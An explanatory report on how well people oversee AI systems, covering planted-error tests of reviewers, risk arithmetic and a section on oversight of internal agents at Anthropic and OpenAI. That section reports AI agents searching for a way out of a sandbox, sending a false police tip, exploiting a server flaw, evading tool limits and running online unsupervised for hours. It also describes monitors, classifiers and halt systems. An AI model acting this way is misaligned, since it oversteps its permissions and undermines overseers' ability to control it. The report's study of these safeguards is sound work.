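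In-Mind accepts much of the evidence but draws a more hopeful conclusion. It says organisations should decide what overseers are for, then design the software, training and working conditions around that purpose, and treat oversight as one of several layers of protection. The hiring example by Gaube and colleagues starts by defining the overseer's purpose, naming the risk that the AI will underrate applicants. An overseer who knows this can look for good applicants with low scores.

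The experiments support Green's doubts about oversight as organisations usually arrange it. The JRC's participants had relevant jobs, full authority to reject the advice, an explanation of every grade and a warning about bias. These conditions cover most of what policies mean by "meaningful" oversight, yet the bias still influenced the participants' choices.

But the results varied greatly with the conditions, as one would expect from the reply to Green. The most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced, and programmers did much better after feedback. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy West Point switched to an AI's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases, compared with 9.0 per cent for the general public, though the two groups differ in more than their training. The Nottingham readers' unaided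 results suggest that clinics could have readers record their own findings before they see the AI's. Green lists this among the measures that deserve further study.

However, better conditions have not yet made overseers reliable. The very experienced radiologists still missed more than half of the wrong suggestions, and the programmers missed about half of the silent defects even after feedback. Help for overseers is also hard to design, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) found in two studies of people judging answers from an AI they knew was usually right.

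None of these experiments tested whether oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems or to blame the wrong people. The first effect is plausible, because In-Mind cites strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human is involved, whether or not that person improves the decisions. Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, agencies justify it in a public report, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the report to public review. Those who believe in better design have little reason to object, since a good design should produce that evidence. They may still disagree with him about systems, such as police facial recognition, that he considers unjust however many errors overseers catch.

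### Measuring a catch rate with planted errors

The bank could test its own loan officers by planting 200 loan files with clearly wrong model recommendations in their queue and counting how many they correct. If they correct 130, the estimated catch rate is 65 per cent.

The estimate is uncertain because another 200 files might have given a different result. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95 per cent interval of

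(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is 0.65, *n* is 200 and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 58 to 71 per cent. If the bank had planted only 20 errors and the officers had caught 13, the estimate would also be 65 per cent, but the interval would run from 43 to 82 per cent, too wide to be of much use.

The calculation treats the files as independent. If two officers handled all of them, the result may not apply to their colleagues. The bank should also publish the results for each type of error. Suppose 100 of the planted files contained an obvious fault, such as a monthly salary recorded as annual, and the officers caught 95. The other 100 contained a subtle fault, such as too much weight on a short gap in employment, and they caught 35. If four in five of the model's real errors are subtle, the expected catch rate in normal work is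 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 35 = 47 per cent. This is well outside the interval, which accounts for chance but not for a difference between the mix of planted errors and the mix of real ones.

The bank must also count how often reviewers change correct outputs. An officer who rejected 45 per cent of recommendations at random, roughly as the JRC's participants did, would catch 45 of the 100 errors in a month's 2,000 refusals. That is more than the 25 the bank's officers caught in the earlier example, but the officer would also reverse 855 of the 1,900 correct refusals. The bank could measure how often officers reject correct recommendations by planting files with correct recommendations among the faulty ones.

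### Making the test realistic and safe

The easiest way to create realistic errors is to base them on ones the system has already made. For a wrong refusal, the bank could take the file of a past borrower who repaid, change the name and other identifying details, and attach a false recommendation to refuse the loan. Independent experts should first confirm that the file gives a reviewer enough reason to object to the refusal, because some loans that looked unwise still get repaid. Reviewers also need their usual sources of information. If they normally telephone applicants, someone has to play the invented applicant on the phone.

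A test overstates how well reviewers catch errors if the errors are too easy to see. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI models, not people, as reviewers, and they caught more than 99 per cent of planted errors. But the evidence against each faulty output was always visible to them, and longer records of how the work had been done made them more inclined to reject it.

People look harder when they expect to find something. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists working without AI read a test set with unusually many cancers. Their sensitivity was markedly higher than in the original screening of the same women, but they also raised more false alarms. The bank should therefore keep planted errors rare. Planting one per 100 refusals would mean 20 a month, so a test with 200 would take ten months. Planting five per 100 would shorten the test to two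 months, but would double the rate of errors the officers see and might make them more alert than usual.

Telling reviewers that tests take place is fairer, as long as they don't know when or which files are used. Secret tests can destroy trust if staff find out, and reviewers who fear punishment may focus on spotting test files. Individual results are more useful for training, provided the bank doesn't discuss a file until it has finished using similar ones. Tests after such feedback measure the reviewers' improved performance rather than how they worked before.

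A planted error must never reach a real person. The bank can list the test files in a register that officers can't see, and have the software hold every decision on those files before it sends a letter or releases money. A named employee should check each day that every planted file has come back, and delete these files from credit records, performance statistics and any data that the bank will use to retrain the model. That employee also has to be available while the test runs, because an officer who mistakes a planted fault for a real one may ask for the model to be switched off.

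A false finding planted in a live patient's record could lead to treatment before anyone removes it, so a hospital should test reviewers on a separate list of past, anonymised scans. Live tests carry a similar risk when an AI agent makes payments or changes software as soon as a reviewer approves, because there may be no time to intercept the error. The organisation can instead run the test on a copy of the system with no connection to real accounts, though reviewers may notice that the work is not real.

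## Oversight of AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, also use their own AI internally. Their staff use the companies' strongest models, including some not yet on sale, as agents that write code and do research. Both companies also run large numbers of agents in training and in evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. The agents act far too often for a person to approve each step, so oversight is mostly human-on-the-loop. The companies restrict what agents can reach, monitor them with software, and call in a person when something looks wrong.

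In 2026, agents at both companies still reached real outside systems without permission. These incidents are useful evidence about oversight because the dates and times of some are known.

### Too many actions to approve

Approving actions one at a time works badly even for a single agent. As OpenAI explained in July 2026, many safety controls block forbidden actions and ask the user to approve sensitive ones. But a model that works alone for hours or days can pursue an unwanted aim through steps that each look harmless. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted its work on an outside website, whereas earlier models had given up. An overseer who saw only a minute of that hour might well have let the model continue.

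The volume of work is the other obstacle. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for agents that had reached the internet by mistake. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, which are logs of what a model read, wrote and did. A simple first scan for signs such as web addresses flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. If a person had spent one minute on each flagged transcript, the job would have taken

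9,200,000 / 60 ≈ 153,000 hours,

or about 77 years of full-time work.

People therefore see mainly what AI monitors pass on to them, which limits the catch rate. For example, if monitors detect 90 per cent of serious incidents and staff respond correctly to 80 per cent of the resulting alerts, the catch rate is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent. Even if staff responded correctly to every alert, it could not exceed 90 per cent.

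### Containment, monitors and reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for research, use by staff, and release to the public. During research, the most capable models train without live internet access, and the company has its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A model needs one review before staff can use it and another before release. Containment reduces the number of incidents that overseers have to catch, but it is not human oversight in the Dagstuhl sense.

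OpenAI also wants a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, before it continues any large training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called this an aspiration in September and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November the company had introduced safety cases. Staff have to write down their reasons, which makes gaps easier to find, but a safety case is still a self-assessment if the company writes and approves it by itself.

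OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers for monitoring running models, which lead up to a human response: probes of the model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. One layer would not be enough. For example, suppose that agents complete a million tasks a day, ten of which need a person's attention, and that a monitor wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000. Staff would receive about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most ten real ones, and would probably soon stop reading them closely. If a more careful layer dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms, about ten would remain. That layer might also dismiss some real incidents, so a company needs to know what share of real incidents all the layers together catch.

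According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and a run stops if they cannot clear the alert in that time. This is a sensible default because an unanswered alert stops the run. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. It relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which helps only as long as that reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

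Anthropic's monitors can act even earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for agents in test environments, a program that sorts their actions into acceptable and suspicious. If an agent tries aggressively to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The block protects outsiders even if nobody reads the alert. The person's job is to find out why it happened and whether other agents have the same problem.

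### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit sending forms, as Anthropic acknowledges in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026).

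The model wrote that it might have information about the case and left the name and contact fields blank. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. This was fortunate for the police, but Anthropic's oversight played no part in stopping the tip.

Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others from tests and everyday internal work. Models had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, sent sensitive forms through real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded a limit on a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

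Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it had disclosed in July and September. It had not yet fully assessed the new cases. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to protect their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot check most of Anthropic's judgements. The Philadelphia case is an exception, because the police found the tip in their own records and confirmed what had happened to it.

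Anthropic's earlier transcript reviews had focused on cybersecurity tests, and it appears to have found these cases after extending the reviews to other tasks with internet access. Spot checks would probably have missed them, because the company runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times and a model may behave differently each time. If a model sends an unwanted form in one run out of 1,000, someone who reads 20 runs has about a 2 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.02).

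CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. They had not known about it until then. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, but the interval was 81 days, closer to three months. This includes both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to tell the police. Better monitoring would shorten only the time to find the tip, while faster disclosure would need somebody whose job is to contact the people affected. White House officials responded to the incidents by telling AI companies that notifying the government and correcting the problems was "not optional".

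*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. It dropped some public tests and rebuilt others to run offline. For these tests, the change gives more protection than a better monitor would, because a model cannot send a form to a website it cannot reach. However, an offline copy may be a poor guide to how a model behaves on the real web. The company has also moved its internal agents to centrally managed systems that minimise internet access and record more of what the agents do.

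In Anthropic's tests, a new tool to detect and block such behaviour stopped every case in the October report. Because the company built the tool with those kinds of behaviour in mind, this is weaker evidence than a test on incidents the designers had never seen. OpenAI comes closer to such a test by using simulated attacks as well as recorded incidents to test its monitors.

### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

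OpenAI had similar problems and twice paused part of its research. In August 2026, it announced that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes what seems to be the same incident, in which an agent left its training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours.

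The pauses are better evidence than a written policy that the company can stop work, because they delayed work it badly wanted to do. But they stopped whole research programmes after an incident, and a company also needs to be able to stop a single agent while an incident is still happening.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs that run models, including training, evaluation and data processing, and stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) explains the steps in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). A monitor that finds a serious problem sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. Each time a job requests more output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds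 because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of fetching them again for every request. OpenAI is working to reduce this delay.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until Control Room is working again, so an agent could not keep running by disabling it. The system already covers all research on OpenAI's frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. But Control Room only cuts off new output. It cannot recall a message the agent has sent, and a program the agent has already started elsewhere may keep running.

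### Time to detect and time to stop

The time to detect runs from an agent's first unwanted action until a person or monitor decides to intervene. The time to stop runs from that decision until the agent can do nothing more. OpenAI's 35 seconds is a time to stop. If an agent takes *r* unwanted actions a minute, takes *D* minutes to detect and takes *S* minutes to stop, the number of unwanted actions is

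*r* × (*D* + *S*).

Suppose that an agent takes one unwanted action every five seconds, or 12 a minute, and that stopping it takes the full 35 seconds.

| Time to detect | Actions before the decision to halt | Actions during the stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 minutes | 60 | 7 | 67 |
| 30 minutes (OpenAI's target for alerts) | 360 | 7 | 367 |
| 2.5 hours | 1,800 | 7 | 1,807 |

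With detection after 30 minutes, an instant stop would prevent only seven of the 367 actions. Halving the time to detect would prevent 180.

The agent that ran for two and a half hours shows why a company should report the time taken to notice a problem separately from the time taken to stop the agent. If OpenAI's staff noticed it after five minutes and spent the rest of the time trying to stop it, stopping it within 35 seconds would have cut the incident from 150 minutes to less than six. If they noticed it after 145 minutes, stopping it that quickly would have saved less than five minutes.

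A halt would have made no difference to the false tip in Philadelphia, because sending a form takes only a moment and the task was long over when Anthropic reported the tip 81 days later. Only blocking the submission, giving the agent clearer instructions or running the test without internet access could have prevented it. Detecting the tip afterwards still allowed the police to check their records and Anthropic to change its tests.

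Detection can take even longer. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a cybersecurity test. The model's instructions described a simulation, but the test, built by an evaluation partner, was connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed the incident because the search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company found that set in August, at least six months after the incident, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

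The average time to detect incidents can look better than it should because it covers only the incidents somebody has found. If a company had calculated its average in July, it would have left out the January incident, and finding that incident in August would have made the average worse. Planted incidents, like the bank's planted loan files, avoid this problem.

The 35 seconds is how fast OpenAI's system can act on an order, and the 81 days is how long Anthropic took to find and report one event, so the figures do not rank the two companies. They do suggest asking other organisations how long they take to notice that an AI system needs to be halted, as well as how quickly they can halt it. More than half of the respondents to ISACA's survey did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system.

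### What METR can check

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. METR has probably had the closest look from outside. For its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people's knowledge, but it did not conclude that they had done so.

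METR also checks whether a company's evidence supports its claims. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text, and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case about the risks of automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about how staff used the models, and METR criticised its sample size, coarse questions and framing. The business surveys discussed earlier have much the same faults.

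METR has since written about automated research again in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. If AI speeds up a company's research, the company may have less time to adapt its monitors and reviews from one model to the next.

The report that METR reviewed in May relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers therefore cannot repeat the analysis, although anyone can repeat the Irish survey's. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR during other work, but METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out of the report.

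This kind of access also depends on the developer's cooperation. METR said in 2025 that its review practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. Anthropic has since commissioned METR to investigate the cybersecurity incidents, with wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. An investigator with such access can check a company's account against the logs, but can still overlook an incident if the relevant transcripts are missing, as happened in Anthropic's own first search.

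### Auditors from 2026 and annual audits from 2028

Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. These deadlines put into practice voluntary commitments the companies made to the White House in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies may choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check, and at the end of December outsiders will be able to verify only that each company has hired an auditor.

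Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes the state's law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A company cannot simply drop out when the results become embarrassing, and yearly results could show whether a weakness persists.

Either kind of audit can verify only what the records open to auditors will show. With policies alone, auditors could confirm that a review or a halt procedure exists. With logs, they could compare the rules with practice, as Ontario's auditors did. For a sample of incidents, they could note when the agent first acted, when the monitor raised an alert, when a person responded and when the output stopped. To estimate how many incidents the monitors miss, auditors would also need to plant test incidents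 or see the results of the company's own tests.

An annual audit also covers a period in which the technology may have changed a great deal. An auditor reporting in 2028 could be describing how a company supervised agents it has since replaced.

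## What a low oversight score implies for risk

How well people watch an AI system is only one of the things that determine how much harm it does. The others are how often the organisation uses the system, how often the system is wrong, and what a mistake costs. A simple estimate combines all four:

expected harm = number of decisions × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × loss per uncaught error.

The result is an average over many similar years. The harm in any single year could be much higher or lower, especially if errors are few but severe.

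### Two invented firms

Suppose a firm uses AI to draft 100,000 emails a year. Two per cent contain an error, staff catch 10 per cent of the errors, and each one they miss costs €5. A small lender uses AI for 2,000 loan decisions a year. Two per cent of these also contain an error, staff catch 60 per cent of the errors, and each one they miss costs €20,000.

| | Email firm | Lender |
|---|---|---|
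| Errors per year | 2,000 | 40 |
| Catch rate | 10% | 60% |
| Uncaught errors | 1,800 | 16 |
| Expected harm | €9,000 | €320,000 |
| Expected harm with no oversight | €10,000 | €800,000 |
| Expected harm with an 80% catch rate | €2,000 | €160,000 |

The email firm has much weaker oversight than the lender, but the lender's expected harm is about 36 times as high. Raising a catch rate from zero to 90 per cent reduces harm by a factor of ten, but an error at the lender does 4,000 times as much harm as one at the email firm. Oversight scores therefore can't be used to rank organisations by risk unless those organisations use AI for similar things.

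It is more useful to estimate how much better oversight would save for a given use. Raising the catch rate by one percentage point saves the email firm €100 a year and the lender €8,000. If staff time costs €40 an hour, reviewing every email for one more minute would cost the email firm about €67,000 and prevent at most €9,000 of harm, so its minimal oversight may be a sensible decision. Reviewing every loan file for ten more minutes would cost the lender about €13,000, which it would recover if the catch rate rose by two points.

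The estimate leaves out the errors that overseers introduce. If the lender's reviewers catch 24 errors but also wrongly change 1 per cent of the 1,960 correct decisions, they add about 20 new errors. If each new error costs as much as each one caught, most of the benefit disappears.

An average loss can also hide rare but very costly errors. Suppose that one email in 100,000 reveals confidential customer data, at a cost of €1 million each time, and that staff catch such emails no more often than other faulty ones. This adds €900,000 to the email firm's expected harm, so the firm carries more risk than the lender. An assessor who asked only about typical errors would miss nearly all of the firm's expected harm.

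The loss should include harm to people outside the organisation. A lender that wrongly refuses a mortgage loses only some interest, but the applicant may lose the chance to buy a home.

### How checks combine

Many organisations use more than one check, and an error does harm only if it gets past all of them. Suppose two checks each catch half the errors. If they are independent, the second catches half of the errors the first misses, so together they catch 75 per cent. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they catch only 50 per cent, and the second check adds nothing.

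Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. They apply it to pairs of AI models that judge the same claims, but it holds for any two checks. If the checks miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, both miss

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The researchers tested 15 models on five datasets. In one comparison, based on the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At a correlation of 0.36, two checks that each catch half the errors together miss 34 per cent (0.25 + 0.36 × 0.25) and catch 66 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 raises the share caught to only 68.5 per cent. Improving one check so that it catches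 70 per cent by itself raises the share to 77 per cent, even if the correlation stays at 0.36.

An organisation choosing an AI model as a second checker should therefore probably consider its accuracy before its model family. But these criteria can conflict because, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, as well as among models from the same developer.

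Two people can also miss the same errors, or try less hard because they know somebody else will check. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked volunteers to find a rare letter hidden in simulated mammograms. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets. Pairs who couldn't see each other's marks found 71 per cent between them, slightly more than the 64 per cent expected from two independent inspectors. They also raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

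In another experiment, the second inspector could see marks that supposedly came from a colleague, and spent about a fifth less time on each image than the first inspector. The pairs still clearly outperformed individuals. However, Cymek cites two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than one person did.

Suppose the lender adds a check that catches half the errors. If the new check is independent of the existing review, the combined catch rate is 80 per cent and expected harm falls from €320,000 to €160,000. If the misses of the two checks have a correlation of 0.36, the combined catch rate is 71 per cent and expected harm falls only to about €231,000. The lender would get the same score in both cases on a survey that counts mechanisms.

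### Incidents and maturity scores

In McKinsey's surveys, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents stayed at roughly 8 per cent while the mean maturity score rose from 2.0 to 2.3. If mature oversight prevents harm, that share should have fallen, other things being equal.

This is weak evidence that maturity makes no difference. With about 750 respondents in one edition and 500 in the next, chance could hide a change of 3 percentage points, so the true rate might have fallen by a third. Organisations were also expanding their use of AI, so a steady rate could mean fewer incidents per system.

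The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports from the same surveys that, among organisations with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent. That comparison rests on only about 60 organisations in the earlier edition and 40 in the later one, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the number of incidents recorded in the public AI Incident Database also rose, from 233 for 2024 to 362 for 2025.

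Surveys disagree widely about how common AI incidents are. *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era*, a survey by the IT services company Infosys, found that 95 per cent of executives reported at least one type of problematic AI incident in two years. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* found that 99 per cent of companies reported financial losses from AI-related risks. McKinsey's figure is 8 per cent, and differing definitions probably explain much of the gap. The OECD definition cited by Stanford HAI requires harm such as injury, a breach of rights or damage to property, whereas Infosys included inaccurate predictions and EY included setbacks to sustainability goals. Infosys also surveyed only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

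Some of these surveys do link stronger controls to smaller losses. EY found that companies that had lost more than $10 million had an average of 4.5 out of ten appropriate controls, compared with 6.4 for those that had lost $1 million or less. But the same executives reported both figures, so those who wanted to flatter their company could have overstated its controls and understated its losses. Infosys found that "leaders" in responsible AI had 39 per cent lower costs per incident than companies in the next two groups, but only 25 of the 1,500 companies were leaders. Both firms sell advice on responsible AI.

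In IBM's 2026 study of data breaches, 92 per cent of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls on their AI, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026). But all 602 organisations in the study had suffered a breach of some kind, so it cannot show whether organisations with such controls are less likely to be breached. Missing controls were also common across the whole sample, where only 40 per cent applied access controls to their AI models and data.

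### Why better oversight can come with more incidents

An incident count can rise simply because staff have started to look for errors or report them. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) studied the same problem in hospitals, using 5.9 million reports from England. Hospitals that reported more incidents did not have significantly higher or lower death rates. Reporting was somewhat more common where staff said the hospital encouraged it, and less common where they said the hospital punished people involved in incidents. The researchers advised against using reporting rates to assess hospital safety.

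The way incidents are discovered can also distort a study of oversight. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They found evidence of the monitoring required by the EU AI Act in 87.5 per cent of incidents that organisations detected internally, but in only 5.3 per cent of those that outsiders exposed. This result is partly circular, because the researchers used the way an incident was detected to decide whether there was evidence of monitoring. Only 24 of the 480 incidents were detected internally, and as Mumtaz and colleagues point out, the database probably misses many that organisations found and fixed before they became public.

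Companies that use AI more have more opportunities for something to go wrong. In the Infosys survey, companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16 per cent higher losses than companies with smaller teams. But they ran at least 24 per cent more AI projects, so their losses per project were probably at least about 6 per cent lower. This comparison is rough because larger teams tend to belong to larger companies, whose projects may be more valuable.

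Some organisations add controls after an incident, so a survey that measures controls and incidents at the same time would show the most controls where incidents had already occurred.

### What cybersecurity researchers found

Nobody seems to have published a study of human oversight of AI that deals with all these problems, but cybersecurity offers a useful parallel. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used a compulsory government survey of Israeli firms from 2020 and 2021 to analyse 993 firms that knew about security guidance the government had issued in 2017. Each firm reported which of 20 controls it had, such as two-factor authentication, and whether it had needed to handle a cyberattack in the past 12 months.

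In the raw data, firms with more controls had more incidents. The researchers attributed this to firms adding controls after an attack and to attractive targets protecting themselves more. To isolate the effect of the controls, they used an instrumental variable, here something that influences how many controls a firm has but is not a reaction to recent attacks. Their variable was whether the firm had fully implemented the 2017 guidance. They reasoned that such firms had probably strengthened their defences before the 12 months in question.

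Firms that had fully implemented the guidance had 15.8 controls on average, and 42 per cent of them had an incident. The other firms averaged 14.7 controls, and 49 per cent had an incident. As a rough estimate, if the 1.1 extra controls explain the whole 7-point difference, each control lowers the chance of an incident by about 6 points.

The full analysis also adjusts for characteristics such as size, industry and use of cloud services. Gandal and colleagues estimate that adopting six basic controls reduces the riskiest firms' chance of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent. Once the analysis allows for timing and exposure, controls are associated with fewer incidents rather than more.

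The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Firms that work through more than 140 pages of guidance may also have more careful staff, so some of the measured effect of the controls may be due to that care. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of research on cyber risk, describes the same reversal. Simple comparisons can make security spending look harmful, but studies that account for threats and exposure find that security helps explain which organisations suffer compromises.

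These results make it plausible that AI oversight prevents harm, even though McKinsey's incident rate stayed flat. They cannot show how much harm it prevents, because two-factor authentication works whether or not anyone is paying attention, while a human reviewer has to notice the error.

### What an assessor can conclude from a low score

A low score is a good reason to suspect that errors go unseen. If nobody reviews a system's outputs or monitors its performance, the organisation may learn of a fault only when a customer complains.

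Responsibility may also be unclear, although this seems less common. In the Stanford HAI figures, only 5 per cent of organisations said that no business function was primarily responsible for AI governance, while 59 per cent named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI. A low score may therefore often mean that the responsible team lacks the skills it needs.

An organisation with a low score may also be breaching its legal duties, such as the European limits on solely automated decisions. This can happen even if all its decisions are correct, so legal risk can be high where expected harm is low.

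A low score does not give a probability of harm. The finding that 53 per cent of Irish organisations had minimal oversight does not mean that 53 per cent are unsafe, since some may resemble the email firm. Serious harm is also possible with a high score. The lender could have all five of the Irish survey's mechanisms and still expect to lose €320,000 a year.

### Questions to ask after a low score

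An assessor can learn more by asking how AI is used before asking how it is overseen. Gaube and colleagues' framework follows a similar order, describing the task, the AI system and its users before the people and tools that oversee them.

1. What does the organisation use the AI for, and whom would a wrong output harm? The answer should cover the worst plausible error and whether anyone could undo it.
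2. How many decisions does the system make or influence, and which of them take effect before a person sees them?
3. How often is the system wrong, and how does the organisation know?
4. Who oversees the system, and do they have enough time, training and authority?
5. What share of the errors do they catch, and how many correct outputs do they wrongly change? Tests with planted files can measure both.
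6. Do the other checks catch the errors that reviewers miss, or do they miss the same ones?
7. How would the organisation discover an error that got past every check, and how quickly could it stop the system?
8. Which legal duties apply, and what records show that the organisation meets them?

The assessor could reasonably stop after the second question for the email firm if no email could do serious damage. The lender should answer all eight questions. If it doesn't know its catch rate, its expected harm could be anything up to €800,000 a year, and measuring that rate would be more useful than adopting another policy to raise its score.
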